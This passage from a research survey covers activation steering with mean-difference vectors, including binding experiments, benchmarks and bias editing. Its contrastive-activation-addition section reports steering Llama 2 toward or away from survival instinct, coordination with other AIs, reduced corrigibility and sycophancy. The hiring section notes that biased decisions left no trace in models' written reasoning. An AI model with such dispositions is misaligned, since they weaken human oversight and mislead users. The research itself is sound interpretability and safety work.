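The model also used the new pairing when the question required another step of reasoning. In one test on LLaMA-65B, the prompt added that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, and then asked which colour one of the people likes. The unedited model was right 73% to 79% of the time, so even a perfect exchange would leave roughly 21% to 27% of answers matching the original pairing. After the single swaps, 24% to 28% of answers matched it.

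### Transfer, scale and an exception

If the model uses the same tags across tasks, vectors from one task should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a task with three people and three countries. They erased the tags, then added back differences measured on various tasks. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

| Source of the differences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
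| The same task with all the names before all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Nothing added back | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

Part of each vector is evidently specific to its task, but most of the effect carries over, even from a task about coloured shapes to one about people's homes. The swaps also worked better in larger models, in both the LLaMA and Pythia families.

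Multiple-choice questions were an exception. Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, read two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and then a film review to classify. Researchers replaced the hidden states for the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it with those from a prompt where the two letters were swapped. This changed nearly all the answers. If the model relied on matching tags, the answers would not have changed, because the word and its place in the list were the same in both prompts. The model apparently stores the letter with the option. Averaging over many letters removes this link, so a mean difference between first and second place would not capture it.

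### How later work revises the picture

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue that the order of the pairs determines the binding. Their prompts list seven objects in seven boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, they found a direction along which the state of a box's label changes steadily with its place in the list. Moving Box Z's state one step along this direction made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and two steps made it answer "map". Some further steps repeated or skipped an object. Adding a scaled difference between the mean states at two places, restricted to the same few dimensions, gave a similar pattern.

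In longer lists, order alone does not explain the model's answers. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) copied the final token's hidden state from one prompt into another. They chose the prompts so that three possible mechanisms would each give a different answer. Suppose the receiving prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. In the other prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. If the copied state holds Ann's position in the list, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the receiving prompt. If it holds the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it holds a pointer to the answer word, the model should answer "pie".

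With 20 groups in the list, place determined the answer at the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the place signal was spread over neighbouring items. The model relied more on the other two mechanisms there. A formula that combines all three matched the output probabilities of Gemma 2 2B with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using place alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

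These figures come from copying whole states, so they are not flip rates for a mean swap. But they suggest a limit to Feng and Steinhardt's result, which used two or three pairs. Averaging over prompts with different names and objects removes the name and the pointer, so the mean difference between two places contains only the place signal. A swap that reverses nearly every answer in a list of two should therefore do worse in the middle of a list of twenty.

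*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the signal for order from the signal for word identity inside the attention mechanism, and edits them individually or together. Training can change which mechanism a model uses. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied on position, while those also trained on images mostly matched content.

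Pairings can also change partway through a prompt, for example when the text says to swap the items in two boxes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues conclude in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) that models gather the relevant context when the question comes, rather than keeping a running record of such changes. Oh and Demberg reached a similar conclusion in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), and then tried a mean swap inside a few attention heads.

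An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and attends most where the two match. If the model finds an answer by matching tags, the query should hold the target tag and the keys should hold the tags of the stored pairs. Oh and Demberg averaged the query and key vectors for each tag over 100 prompts. They then shifted the query toward the other tag, exchanged the tags in the keys, or shifted the query and the original pair's keys together. The table shows how often the heads' attention switched to the other pair.

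| Edit | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 47% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Keys | 31% | 14% | 30% | 36% |
| Query and keys | 12% | 8% | 34% | 27% |
| Random vector | 6% | 8% | 5% | 12% |

In Gemma 2 9B, shifting either the keys or the query redirected attention, and shifting both nearly cancelled the effect, as matching predicts. In Gemma 3 12B, no edit did much better than a random vector. In the Llama models, only shifting the keys had an effect, and shifting the query as well did not undo it. These heads therefore don't seem to match tags the way the theory describes, at least not in a form that a mean difference can capture.

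Redirecting attention doesn't always change the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, shifting only the keys of the boxes switched attention in 42% of cases but hardly changed the scores of the two answers. Shifting the keys of the objects changed both.

The best of these edits switched the answer in fewer than half the cases, whereas Feng and Steinhardt reversed nearly all answers. Feng and Steinhardt edited the states of the names or countries at every layer, while Oh and Demberg edited a small group of heads on a harder task, so the model may have had other ways to reach the original answer.

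### How training changes the flip rate

The experiments above mostly used already trained models, whose training data the experimenters had not chosen. Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns described earlier, and varied how diverse the training data were. The table shows how the flip rate of their mean swap changed with this diversity.

| What they varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
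|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that always play the same role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

Li and Webb tested the swap on networks trained with 100 tokens and two rules. When these networks first reached 95% accuracy on new prompts, the swap flipped only 5% of their answers. A network can therefore solve the task almost perfectly and still hardly respond to the swap.

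Li and Webb conclude that these networks rely on statistics about individual tokens rather than on an abstract rule. The flip rate alone supports only the narrower conclusion that no single shift, the same for all tokens, controls the rule at that position. If a network stored the rule in a different direction for each token, these directions could cancel in the average even though each state contained the rule. Copying a whole state from a prompt with the other rule would help distinguish such a network from one that relies on token statistics.

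The flip rate of the small-vocabulary networks rose sharply when training continued long after their accuracy had levelled off. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the standard 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy converged, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A much smaller two-layer network took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacks the capacity for the statistical shortcut and has to learn the rule directly.

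The flip rate also correlated with how well the networks handled unfamiliar prompts. In the token-role experiments, some tokens appeared only as A and others only as B during training, and Li and Webb then tested the networks with these roles reversed. With a 100-token vocabulary, networks trained without fixed roles did well, but those trained with fixed roles for every token failed. With a large vocabulary, the networks passed at every level of bias. Because this test involves no editing, it is separate evidence that some networks had learned the rule and others a shortcut.

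Not every low flip rate in the table supports this explanation. The networks trained on 200 examples memorised them and never learned to answer new prompts. They had no working rule that a swap could exchange, so their flip rate shows only that they failed to learn the task. The comparison between two and ten rules also changes the pattern length, from three tokens to five.

The result for fixed roles is harder to interpret because Li and Webb estimated the means on prompts that kept the roles from training, but measured the flip rate on prompts that reversed them. With fixed roles, the third token of a training-style ABA prompt always comes from one set of tokens, and that of an ABB prompt from the other, so the mean difference includes the difference between the two sets as well as the rule. In a reversed ABA prompt, the third token already comes from the set that normally goes with ABB,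 so the swap pushes the state further toward that set instead of exchanging one for the other. This mismatch could explain some of the fall from 98% to near zero.

The results did not depend on the transformer's design. A plain network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, and its flip rate fell as the transformer's did when more tokens had fixed roles.

Li and Webb repeated the test on a small version of the binding task. A prompt gives two pairs and then repeats one name, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the network has to answer "tall", though the experiment used arbitrary tokens instead of these words. At the last token, they swapped the average state for questions about the first pair with the average for questions about the second. They estimated the averages on half of the names and tested the swap on the other half. The flip rate was 100% with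 varied data, 44% with fixed roles for all tokens, and 23% with a vocabulary setting of five. One likely reason the swap still worked in many cases with fixed roles is that a word's role as a name or an attribute doesn't reveal which pair it belongs to, so the network still has to learn the pairing.

### Deleting, adding and replacing a concept

When a mean swap changes a model's answer, either the subtraction or the addition could be responsible. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) tested the two steps separately in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. Each of their prompts depends on an intermediate concept that the prompt doesn't name. One asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model presumably has to represent "black hole" to find it. Each prompt has a partner that asks the same kind of question about a different concept.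 The edit is meant to replace the first concept with the partner's, so that the model gives the partner's answer.

They compute each concept direction from a single fixed prompt rather than from a difference between group means. The prompt asks the model to remember the concept and then continues with a sentence about the capital of France. They take the hidden states over that sentence, subtract the usual state at each position, and average the results. To carry the vector to other layers, they use an estimate of how changes at each layer affect the final one. They also delete a concept differently, by removing the state's own component along the concept's direction instead of subtracting a fixed vector. They take the strength of the addition from the partner prompt's hidden state.

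The test covered 2,400 swaps on each of five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the five models. A swap is clean if the partner's answer is among the ten most probable tokens and the original answer is not.

| Edit | Partner's answer in the top ten | Original answer still in the top ten | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and add | 46% | 16% | 40% |
| Add only | 40% | 32% | 28% |
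| Delete only | 5% | 36% | 1% |
| Add a random direction | 3% | 94% | 1% |

Deleting the original concept alone often removed its answer, but the partner's answer appeared hardly more often than with a random vector. Most of the effect on the partner's answer came from adding the partner concept. The full replacement, which does both, kept the original answer in the top ten half as often as addition alone, so the deletion mainly suppresses the original answer. Compared with addition alone, the full replacement raised the rate of clean swaps from 55% to 59% in Llama 3.3 70B and from 7% to 16% in Qwen3.6 27B.

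Reaching the top ten is a weaker requirement than flipping the answer, so the 40% here is not comparable with the flip rates near 100% in the simpler tasks. The random directions controlled only for the addition. Deleting an equally large random component might also have suppressed some of the original answers. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may not represent the intended concept. It could have learned a direct link between the description and "event horizon", in which case replacing "black hole" would have little effect.

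### What a flipped answer proves

A high flip rate shows that the edit is enough to redirect the answer. The model might not use the same direction to reach its answer without the edit, because the edit could work through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network. The network turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals $x$. The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output depends on the input only through the third.

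Suppose the input is 1, so the state is $(1, 0, 1)$, and an experimenter wants the network to behave as if the input were 3, which has the state $(3, 0, 3)$. Copying the third entry gives $(1, 0, 3)$ and an output of 3. If the experimenter instead copies only the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the output is also 3. The two states differ by $\sqrt 2$ along this direction, so the edit adds $(1, 1, 0)$ and the state becomes $(2, 1, 1)$, which gives $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. This edit produces the intended output by changing the idle second entry, while the third entry, which normally carries the signal, stays the same.

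Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", the model has to predict the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had found that one MLP layer contributes almost nothing to this prediction. They searched that layer with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a direction so that copying the component along it changes the answer. Copying along the trained direction reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 47%, while copying all the layer's activations increased the lead by 8%. When they deleted the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank from 47% to 13.5%. Deleting that part should have made little difference if the rest of the direction carried the signal by itself.

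Wu and colleagues challenge the idle-pathway reading of such cases in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the labels are partly arbitrary in the tiny network. Rotating the coordinates of the hidden state makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal, and two other directions become the disconnected and idle ones. They argue that the distinction is more meaningful in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

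### Does the objection apply to mean swaps?

The misleading directions came from a search for a large effect, and nobody trains a mean difference to change the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show why this matters. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the hidden states of two inputs, and let $w$ be the gradient of the answer's score, which describes how the score responds to small changes in the state. To first order (if the score changes in proportion to the edit), copying the whole state changes the score by $w \cdot \Delta$. Copying only the component along a unit vector $d$ changes it by

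$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

When $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, copying the whole state raises the score by 1, and so does copying along $\Delta$. Copying along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ raises it by 1.21, because this edit also changes the second entry, where the two inputs do not differ. In the simplest case of the idle pathway, $w = (0, 1)$, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ still raises the score by 0.5.

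A method that rewards larger effects will pick such directions. On a film-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz used DAS on the last hidden state of a small Qwen model. The trained direction changed the answer's score three times as much as replacing the entire state did. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared across the models they tested.

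A mean swap adds the mean difference $r$, the average of $\Delta$. To first order, its effect is $w \cdot r$. If $w$ is the same for all inputs, this is also the average effect of copying whole states from one group to the other, so a swap at strength 1 cannot produce an excess. In the tiny network, the mean difference between inputs of 1 and inputs of 3 is $(2, 0, 2)$. Adding it leaves the idle second entry at zero and changes the answer through the third entry, as normally happens.

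This protection has limits. Later layers are not linear, and in the hand-built circuit described earlier, adding the mean difference switched on a unit that no natural input uses. A strength above 1 also moves the state beyond the normal difference between the groups, and adding the difference repeatedly at many layers can do the same.

The most direct check is to copy whole hidden states at the same place and compare the effects. Feng and Steinhardt did this before trying mean differences. When they replaced the stored state for one country with the state for another country from a different prompt, the model paired the new country with the original name. When they also replaced the name's state, the model answered with the new country when asked about the new name, but gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities when asked about the old one. Li and Webb copied the outputs of attention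 heads between prompts and found that three heads in the first layer carried the rule to the third token. In ordinary runs, these heads attended from the third token to the earlier token that matched it, as a network must to tell ABA from ABB.

Even copying whole states can create unnatural combinations, because the rest of the prompt keeps its original states. In one small Pythia model, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying the states at two word positions changed the answer about 1.2 times as much as changing the entire input did.

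Tests on new inputs address a different part of the objection, that a vector might fit only a few particular prompts. Li and Webb used fresh tokens, and Feng and Steinhardt's vectors worked across tasks, so neither result depends on such a fit. However, an idle pathway could respond to new prompts just as reliably, so these results do not show that the model normally uses the direction.

Erasing the difference gives better evidence that the model normally uses it. When Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs the same tags, the model could no longer match each person to the right country. If the tags had worked only through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, the normal pathway should still have produced the right answer. In Li and Webb's rule task, the additions build up across layers, so it is less clear whether they work through the normal pathway. Comparing a swap at a single layer with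 a copy of the whole state at the same token would help to settle this.

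## Tests on open-ended behaviour

When the target is a tone, a character trait or a topic, no single token counts as the right answer. A reply can flatter the user in many ways, for example, so researchers can't compute a flip rate. Instead, they usually score the text with a trained classifier or a second language model, called a judge.

In open-ended tests, experimenters usually add the vector at every token the model writes, to keep the whole reply in verse or in a flattering tone, for example. The effect can build up over a long reply because the model continues from words it wrote under the edit. Most experimenters also try a range of strengths and keep the one that scores best, instead of relying on a plain swap.

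### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

Contrastive activation addition is the standard form of the method. One of the behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues studied is corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. A typical question tells the model that its developers want it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. The procedure is as follows:

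1. For each behaviour, compute the mean difference between the two answer letters, as described earlier.
2. Rescale the behaviours' vectors at each layer to a common length.
3. Add and subtract the vector at each layer in turn, and pick the layer where this changes the answers to held-out questions most. This was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually layer 14 or 15 in the larger model.
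4. Give the model an open-ended question, and add the vector at every position after the prompt.
5. Ask a judge, in this case GPT-4, how much of the behaviour the reply shows.

After the rescaling in step 2, a strength of 1 no longer exactly equals the distance between the two groups. The vector also comes from a single letter in a multiple-choice test, so it was not obvious that it would work on ordinary prose.

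Steering often changed the model's open-ended answers. Llama 2 agreed that eating only dessert was a great idea when the sycophancy vector was added at strength 2, and politely disagreed when the vector was subtracted. The table gives GPT-4's average ratings of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 50 questions per behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
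| Coordination with other AIs | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

The seventh behaviour, refusal, hardly changed. Adding the vector raised all six scores in the table, but by very different amounts, and subtracting it made coordination with other AIs more common instead of less. (The scale nominally ran from 1 to 10, but several averages are below 1, so GPT-4 must have given some zeros.)

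Panickssery and colleagues also compared the vectors with system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. On multiple-choice questions in the 13-billion-parameter model, the vector alone beat the prompt alone for four of the seven behaviours, and the two together beat the prompt alone for five. For corrigibility, the probability of the matching answer was 0.57 with neither, 0.79 with the prompt, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both.

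The researchers tested the model's general abilities with questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and concluded that the edits did little harm. Adding the vectors changed the average probability of the right answer from 0.63 to between 0.59 and 0.65. But each question had been reduced to two options, so guessing would score 0.50. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average to 0.57, which removed nearly half of the model's lead over guessing.

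### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on a much larger scale. It took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's hidden states into many separate features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it. The models under test wrote another 72 responses without any special instruction, for contrast. These models were Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, each edited at two layers.

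For the detection test, each method had to pick out new texts that contained the concept. Some of the other texts were deliberately confusing and used a related word in a different sense. For the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions at each of 14 strengths. Five instructions served to choose the best strength for each concept, and the other five gave the score. A judge rated from 0 to 2 how well each reply expressed the concept ($C$), how well it addressed the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

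$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. A fluent, relevant reply that only partly expresses the concept scores $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$. Gibberish about the Golden Gate Bridge scores nothing, as does a perfect answer that never mentions it.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
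| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were the best detectors, with no significant difference between them. In steering, prompting beat every method that edits hidden states. Prompting improved with model size, from about 0.7 in the small model to 1.07 in the larger one, but the mean difference didn't. It scored 0.297 at the earlier layer and 0.178 at the later layer of the small model, and 0.322 and 0.158 at those of the larger one.

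The way the groups were built probably put the mean difference at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the texts in one group and Gemma wrote those in the other, so the vector includes any consistent difference between their styles. Xenos and colleagues' reference, the average over all the concepts, cancels this difference because GPT-4o-mini wrote about every concept. That may be one reason this reference worked better on this benchmark.

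The result contradicted much of the earlier literature. Wehner and colleagues surveyed published comparisons and found that editing representations tended to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. The choice of task could explain some of the disagreement. Prompting on AxBench only requires asking for a topic, which a chat model readily writes about. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 for behaviours such as survival instinct, which its safety training may have discouraged.

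### The ranking in 2026

Newer methods do beat prompting on AxBench's score. Heyman and Vandeputte, for example, train an edit whose strength varies from token to token, to imitate how a prompt changes the hidden states. But a method can score higher on AxBench and still cause damage that the benchmark doesn't measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 23 methods on a wider set of side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. On both Gemma models, no activation edit beat prompting at expressing the concept without causing more side effects overall.

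The table shows part of the comparison for Gemma-2-2B, on the same 0-to-2 scales as AxBench. All figures are changes from the unedited model. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Language | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompting | Others | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's edit, all layers | English | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
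| Heyman and Vandeputte's edit, all layers | Others | 1.34 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Mean difference | English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | Others | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The mean difference expressed the concept as strongly in the other languages as in English but did more than twice as much harm. Someone who tuned the strength on English prompts alone would not notice the extra harm.

Training the added vector seems to help more than making the edit more complicated. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) also tests on *AxBench* concepts, where a learned shift scored 0.867 on Gemma-2-2B and LoRA scored 0.914. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the paper tuned each method differently. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines, based on tests that try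 20 strengths for each feature.

### Which tasks respond

Steering with a mean difference adds the same vector for every question, so it should change a general tendency more easily than it supplies a missing fact. Cui and Chen (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Painless Activation Steering*, which tested steering on 18 multiple-choice tasks with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The procedure runs the model on labelled training questions and builds the two groups from the results, so it needs no hand-written pairs. In one version, the target group consists of the questions the model got wrong, each followed by the correct answer, and the source group has the same questions followed by the model's wrong answers. If the model answered that London was the capital of France, the target group would have that question with "Paris" and the source group would have it with "London".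 Another version compares the questions the model got right with those it got wrong, so its groups also differ in subject and difficulty.

The best versions of the vector raised accuracy by 10.1 percentage points on ten tests of social bias, 5.2 points on three tests of moral judgement, and 34.8 points on two tests of truthfulness and sycophancy. On science questions and a law-school admission test, only one of the three models improved consistently. The matched version of the vector worked best on social bias, but the version with different questions in each group worked best on moral judgement, so confounds did not always make it worse.

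Cui and Chen point out that adding a fixed vector amounts to changing a single bias term in the network, while fine-tuning can change nearly all the weights. A bias term can make every answer more cautious, but it can't make the model answer "Paris" to one question and "photosynthesis" to the next. Some of the gain on social bias may come from this added caution, because the right answer to many of those questions is that there isn't enough information to tell. Steering still improved all ten bias tests when Cui and Chen removed the answer options and had GPT-4o grade free-form answers.

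The results also depend on how specific the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) scores control over personality, sentiment and language at three levels of detail. On Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference scored 2.76 at the coarsest level and 0.07 at the finest. The score for a vector trained directly for steering fell only from 2.94 to 1.72, and prompting averaged about 3.0 over all levels. Steering with the mean difference can evidently make a text more cheerful, but it does badly when the request is detailed.

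### Choosing attention heads by their causal effect

All these methods edit the residual stream at one or more layers. One can also edit the outputs of individual attention heads, which leaves most of the model unchanged but requires choosing which heads to edit. A common way is to train a probe on each head and pick the heads whose probes are most accurate. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur et al., 2026) instead picks the heads that have the largest effect on the reply.

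They start from pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as an instruction to answer in prose or in verse, and save the model's reply to each. They then patch one head's output from the verse prompt into a run on the prose prompt, and compute

$$\log p(\text{verse reply}) - \log p(\text{prose reply}).$$

A higher value means the head favours verse more. The calculation uses the full saved replies, so it doesn't need a judge or a single token that stands for verse. The method averages the value over 50 pairs, ranks the heads, and steers the top few per cent by adding each head's mean difference.

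A judge model then scored the replies. An edit succeeded only if the reply got full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. In the sycophancy task, the user says they love a haiku, and the edited model should criticise it as freely as if the user had said they hated it. The table gives success rates for mean differences, averaged over 120 combinations of strength and number of heads.

| Task | Model | Heads chosen by causal effect | Heads chosen by probe | Random heads |
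|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | Qwen 14B | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| Verse | OLMo 13B | 34% | 12% | 11% |
| Verse | SOLAR 10.7B | 46% | 15% | 13% |
| Less sycophancy | Qwen 14B | 78% | 66% | 64% |
| Less sycophancy | OLMo 13B | 70% | 64% | 53% |
| Less sycophancy | SOLAR 10.7B | 79% | 71% | 60% |

For verse, heads with accurate probes were on average hardly better than random ones. But the averages include many poor settings, and with a good setting the choice of heads can matter much less. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues edited every head in Qwen, a plain swap produced verse 94% of the time at strength 1, 100% at strength 2, 72% at strength 3 and only 4% at strength 5.

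Selecting heads helps when the edit has to be small. With 4% of the heads and a strength of 10, the success rate was 80% for heads chosen by causal effect, 36% for those chosen by probes and 0% for those chosen at random. Yet a different random draw, of 6% of the heads, reached 98% at the same strength. A few heads apparently produce most of the effect, and a random draw can include them by chance.

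The 94% for a plain swap probably overstates how well the method works. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues computed a separate vector for each token position of the prompt, and the prompts in each pair differed by one word. Adding every head's mean difference at every position is therefore close to changing "prose" to "verse" in the prompt itself. With the best settings, success on prompts from other datasets ranged from about 20% to 80% for verse, depending on the model, and from 10% to 30% for sycophancy.

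### Character traits

Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced in 2025, apply the mean difference to traits such as sycophancy, malice or a tendency to make things up. Their averages come from replies the model writes with and without the trait, whereas contrastive activation addition takes its averages from an answer letter. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) adapts this method. It uses prompts that encourage or discourage a trait and has the model answer 40 questions three times each. A judge scores every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The vector is the mean difference over all the tokens of the replies. The paper then tests layers at a steering strength of 2 and keeps the one with the strongest trait among those where coherence stays at 50 or more.

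Such vectors can increase a trait by degrees. *PERSONA* (2026) tests both ends of the five standard personality dimensions, such as introversion and extraversion, at strengths from −1 to 2. Three judge models all rated the traits as more strongly expressed at higher strengths, although some traits resisted steering, which the paper attributes to safety training. The source of the vector affects the quality of the text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), replies from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 averaged 71 out of 100 for coherence with vectors taken from dialogue and 56 with vectors taken from descriptions of a character.

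Judges can agree because they all make the same error. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces degenerate text, which a judge may mistake for the target behaviour, for example by scoring nonsense as hallucination. A separate coherence score guards against this but doesn't measure accuracy. The judge's instructions in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) state that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100 for coherence.

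Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran the strictest controls. He applied contrastive activation addition to seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and fixed each layer and strength before testing on new questions. On average, the edits moved the probability of the matching answer by 0.124 in the intended direction. He compared this with three kinds of control vector:

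- random vectors of the same length
- vectors from the same examples with the two answers exchanged in a random half of the pairs
- random vectors scaled until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did

The average effect of all three controls was close to zero. The last is the strictest, because even a short vector can disrupt the model a lot.

Raj then let the models write freely, and a judge rated the replies from 0 to 4 without knowing which came from edited models. Sycophancy averaged 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without an edit and 2.77 with the vector added. For hallucination, the unedited models averaged 1.86, and both adding and subtracting the vector raised the score to about 2.08. Both edits would be expected to raise the score if they mainly made the text worse and the judge counted the resulting errors as hallucination.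 The same vectors had shifted answers to multiple-choice questions in the intended direction.

### Hiring decisions

In hiring, the aim is to make the model treat demographic groups alike, so a full swap of group means would go too far. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, instead moved hidden states to the midpoint between the groups.

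One study gave language models real résumés and changed only the names, so that the same candidate appeared to be Black or White, male or female. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the models showed little bias. When the prompt also described a real company and its culture, the share of candidates invited to interview differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

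For the edit, they averaged hidden states over all tokens of a separate set of invented scenarios, took the difference between the two groups' means, and divided each entry by its standard deviation. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction $u$. At every layer and every token, they then set the state's component along $u$ to the value halfway between the two groups:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - m)\,u, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_A + \mu_B)\cdot u.$$

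This is affine concept editing with the midpoint as the target, applied to race and gender together. (Because of the division, $u$ is not quite parallel to the mean difference, and the edit doesn't make the group means fully equal. If the means differ by $(3, 3)$ and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, a difference of $(-0.6, 1.8)$ remains.)

The edit reduced the gap to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. A model that rejected everyone would also have no gap, so Karvonen and Marks checked the overall acceptance rate in settings without bias, where it changed by at most 1.8 points.

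A second test replaced the names with membership of a college alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. The models again favoured the candidates signalled as Black, and the edit again removed most of the gap, although its directions came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. The colleges also differ in prestige and location, but a direction for race would be unlikely to remove a preference based on those.

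MMLU accuracy fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. Setting the component to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

This bias showed up only in the difference in interview rates. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of several commercial models in settings where the models' decisions were biased, and found no mention of race or gender. A judge that read the models' explanations would therefore have missed the bias.

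### What stronger steering costs

In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength made replies less relevant to the instruction with every method they tested. At the earlier layers, the target concept also became less evident in the replies once the strength passed a certain point. Panickssery and colleagues had already limited the strengths they used, after checks with both GPT-4 and human readers showed that higher strengths made the text worse.

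Raj measured how much steering could change a model's behaviour while limiting the damage to its test scores. For each model, behaviour and direction of steering, he chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the drop in score on three tests of knowledge and common sense within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then checked on new questions whether the behaviour still changed and the drop stayed within the limit.

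| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength | Of these, still within the limit and effective on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (77%) |

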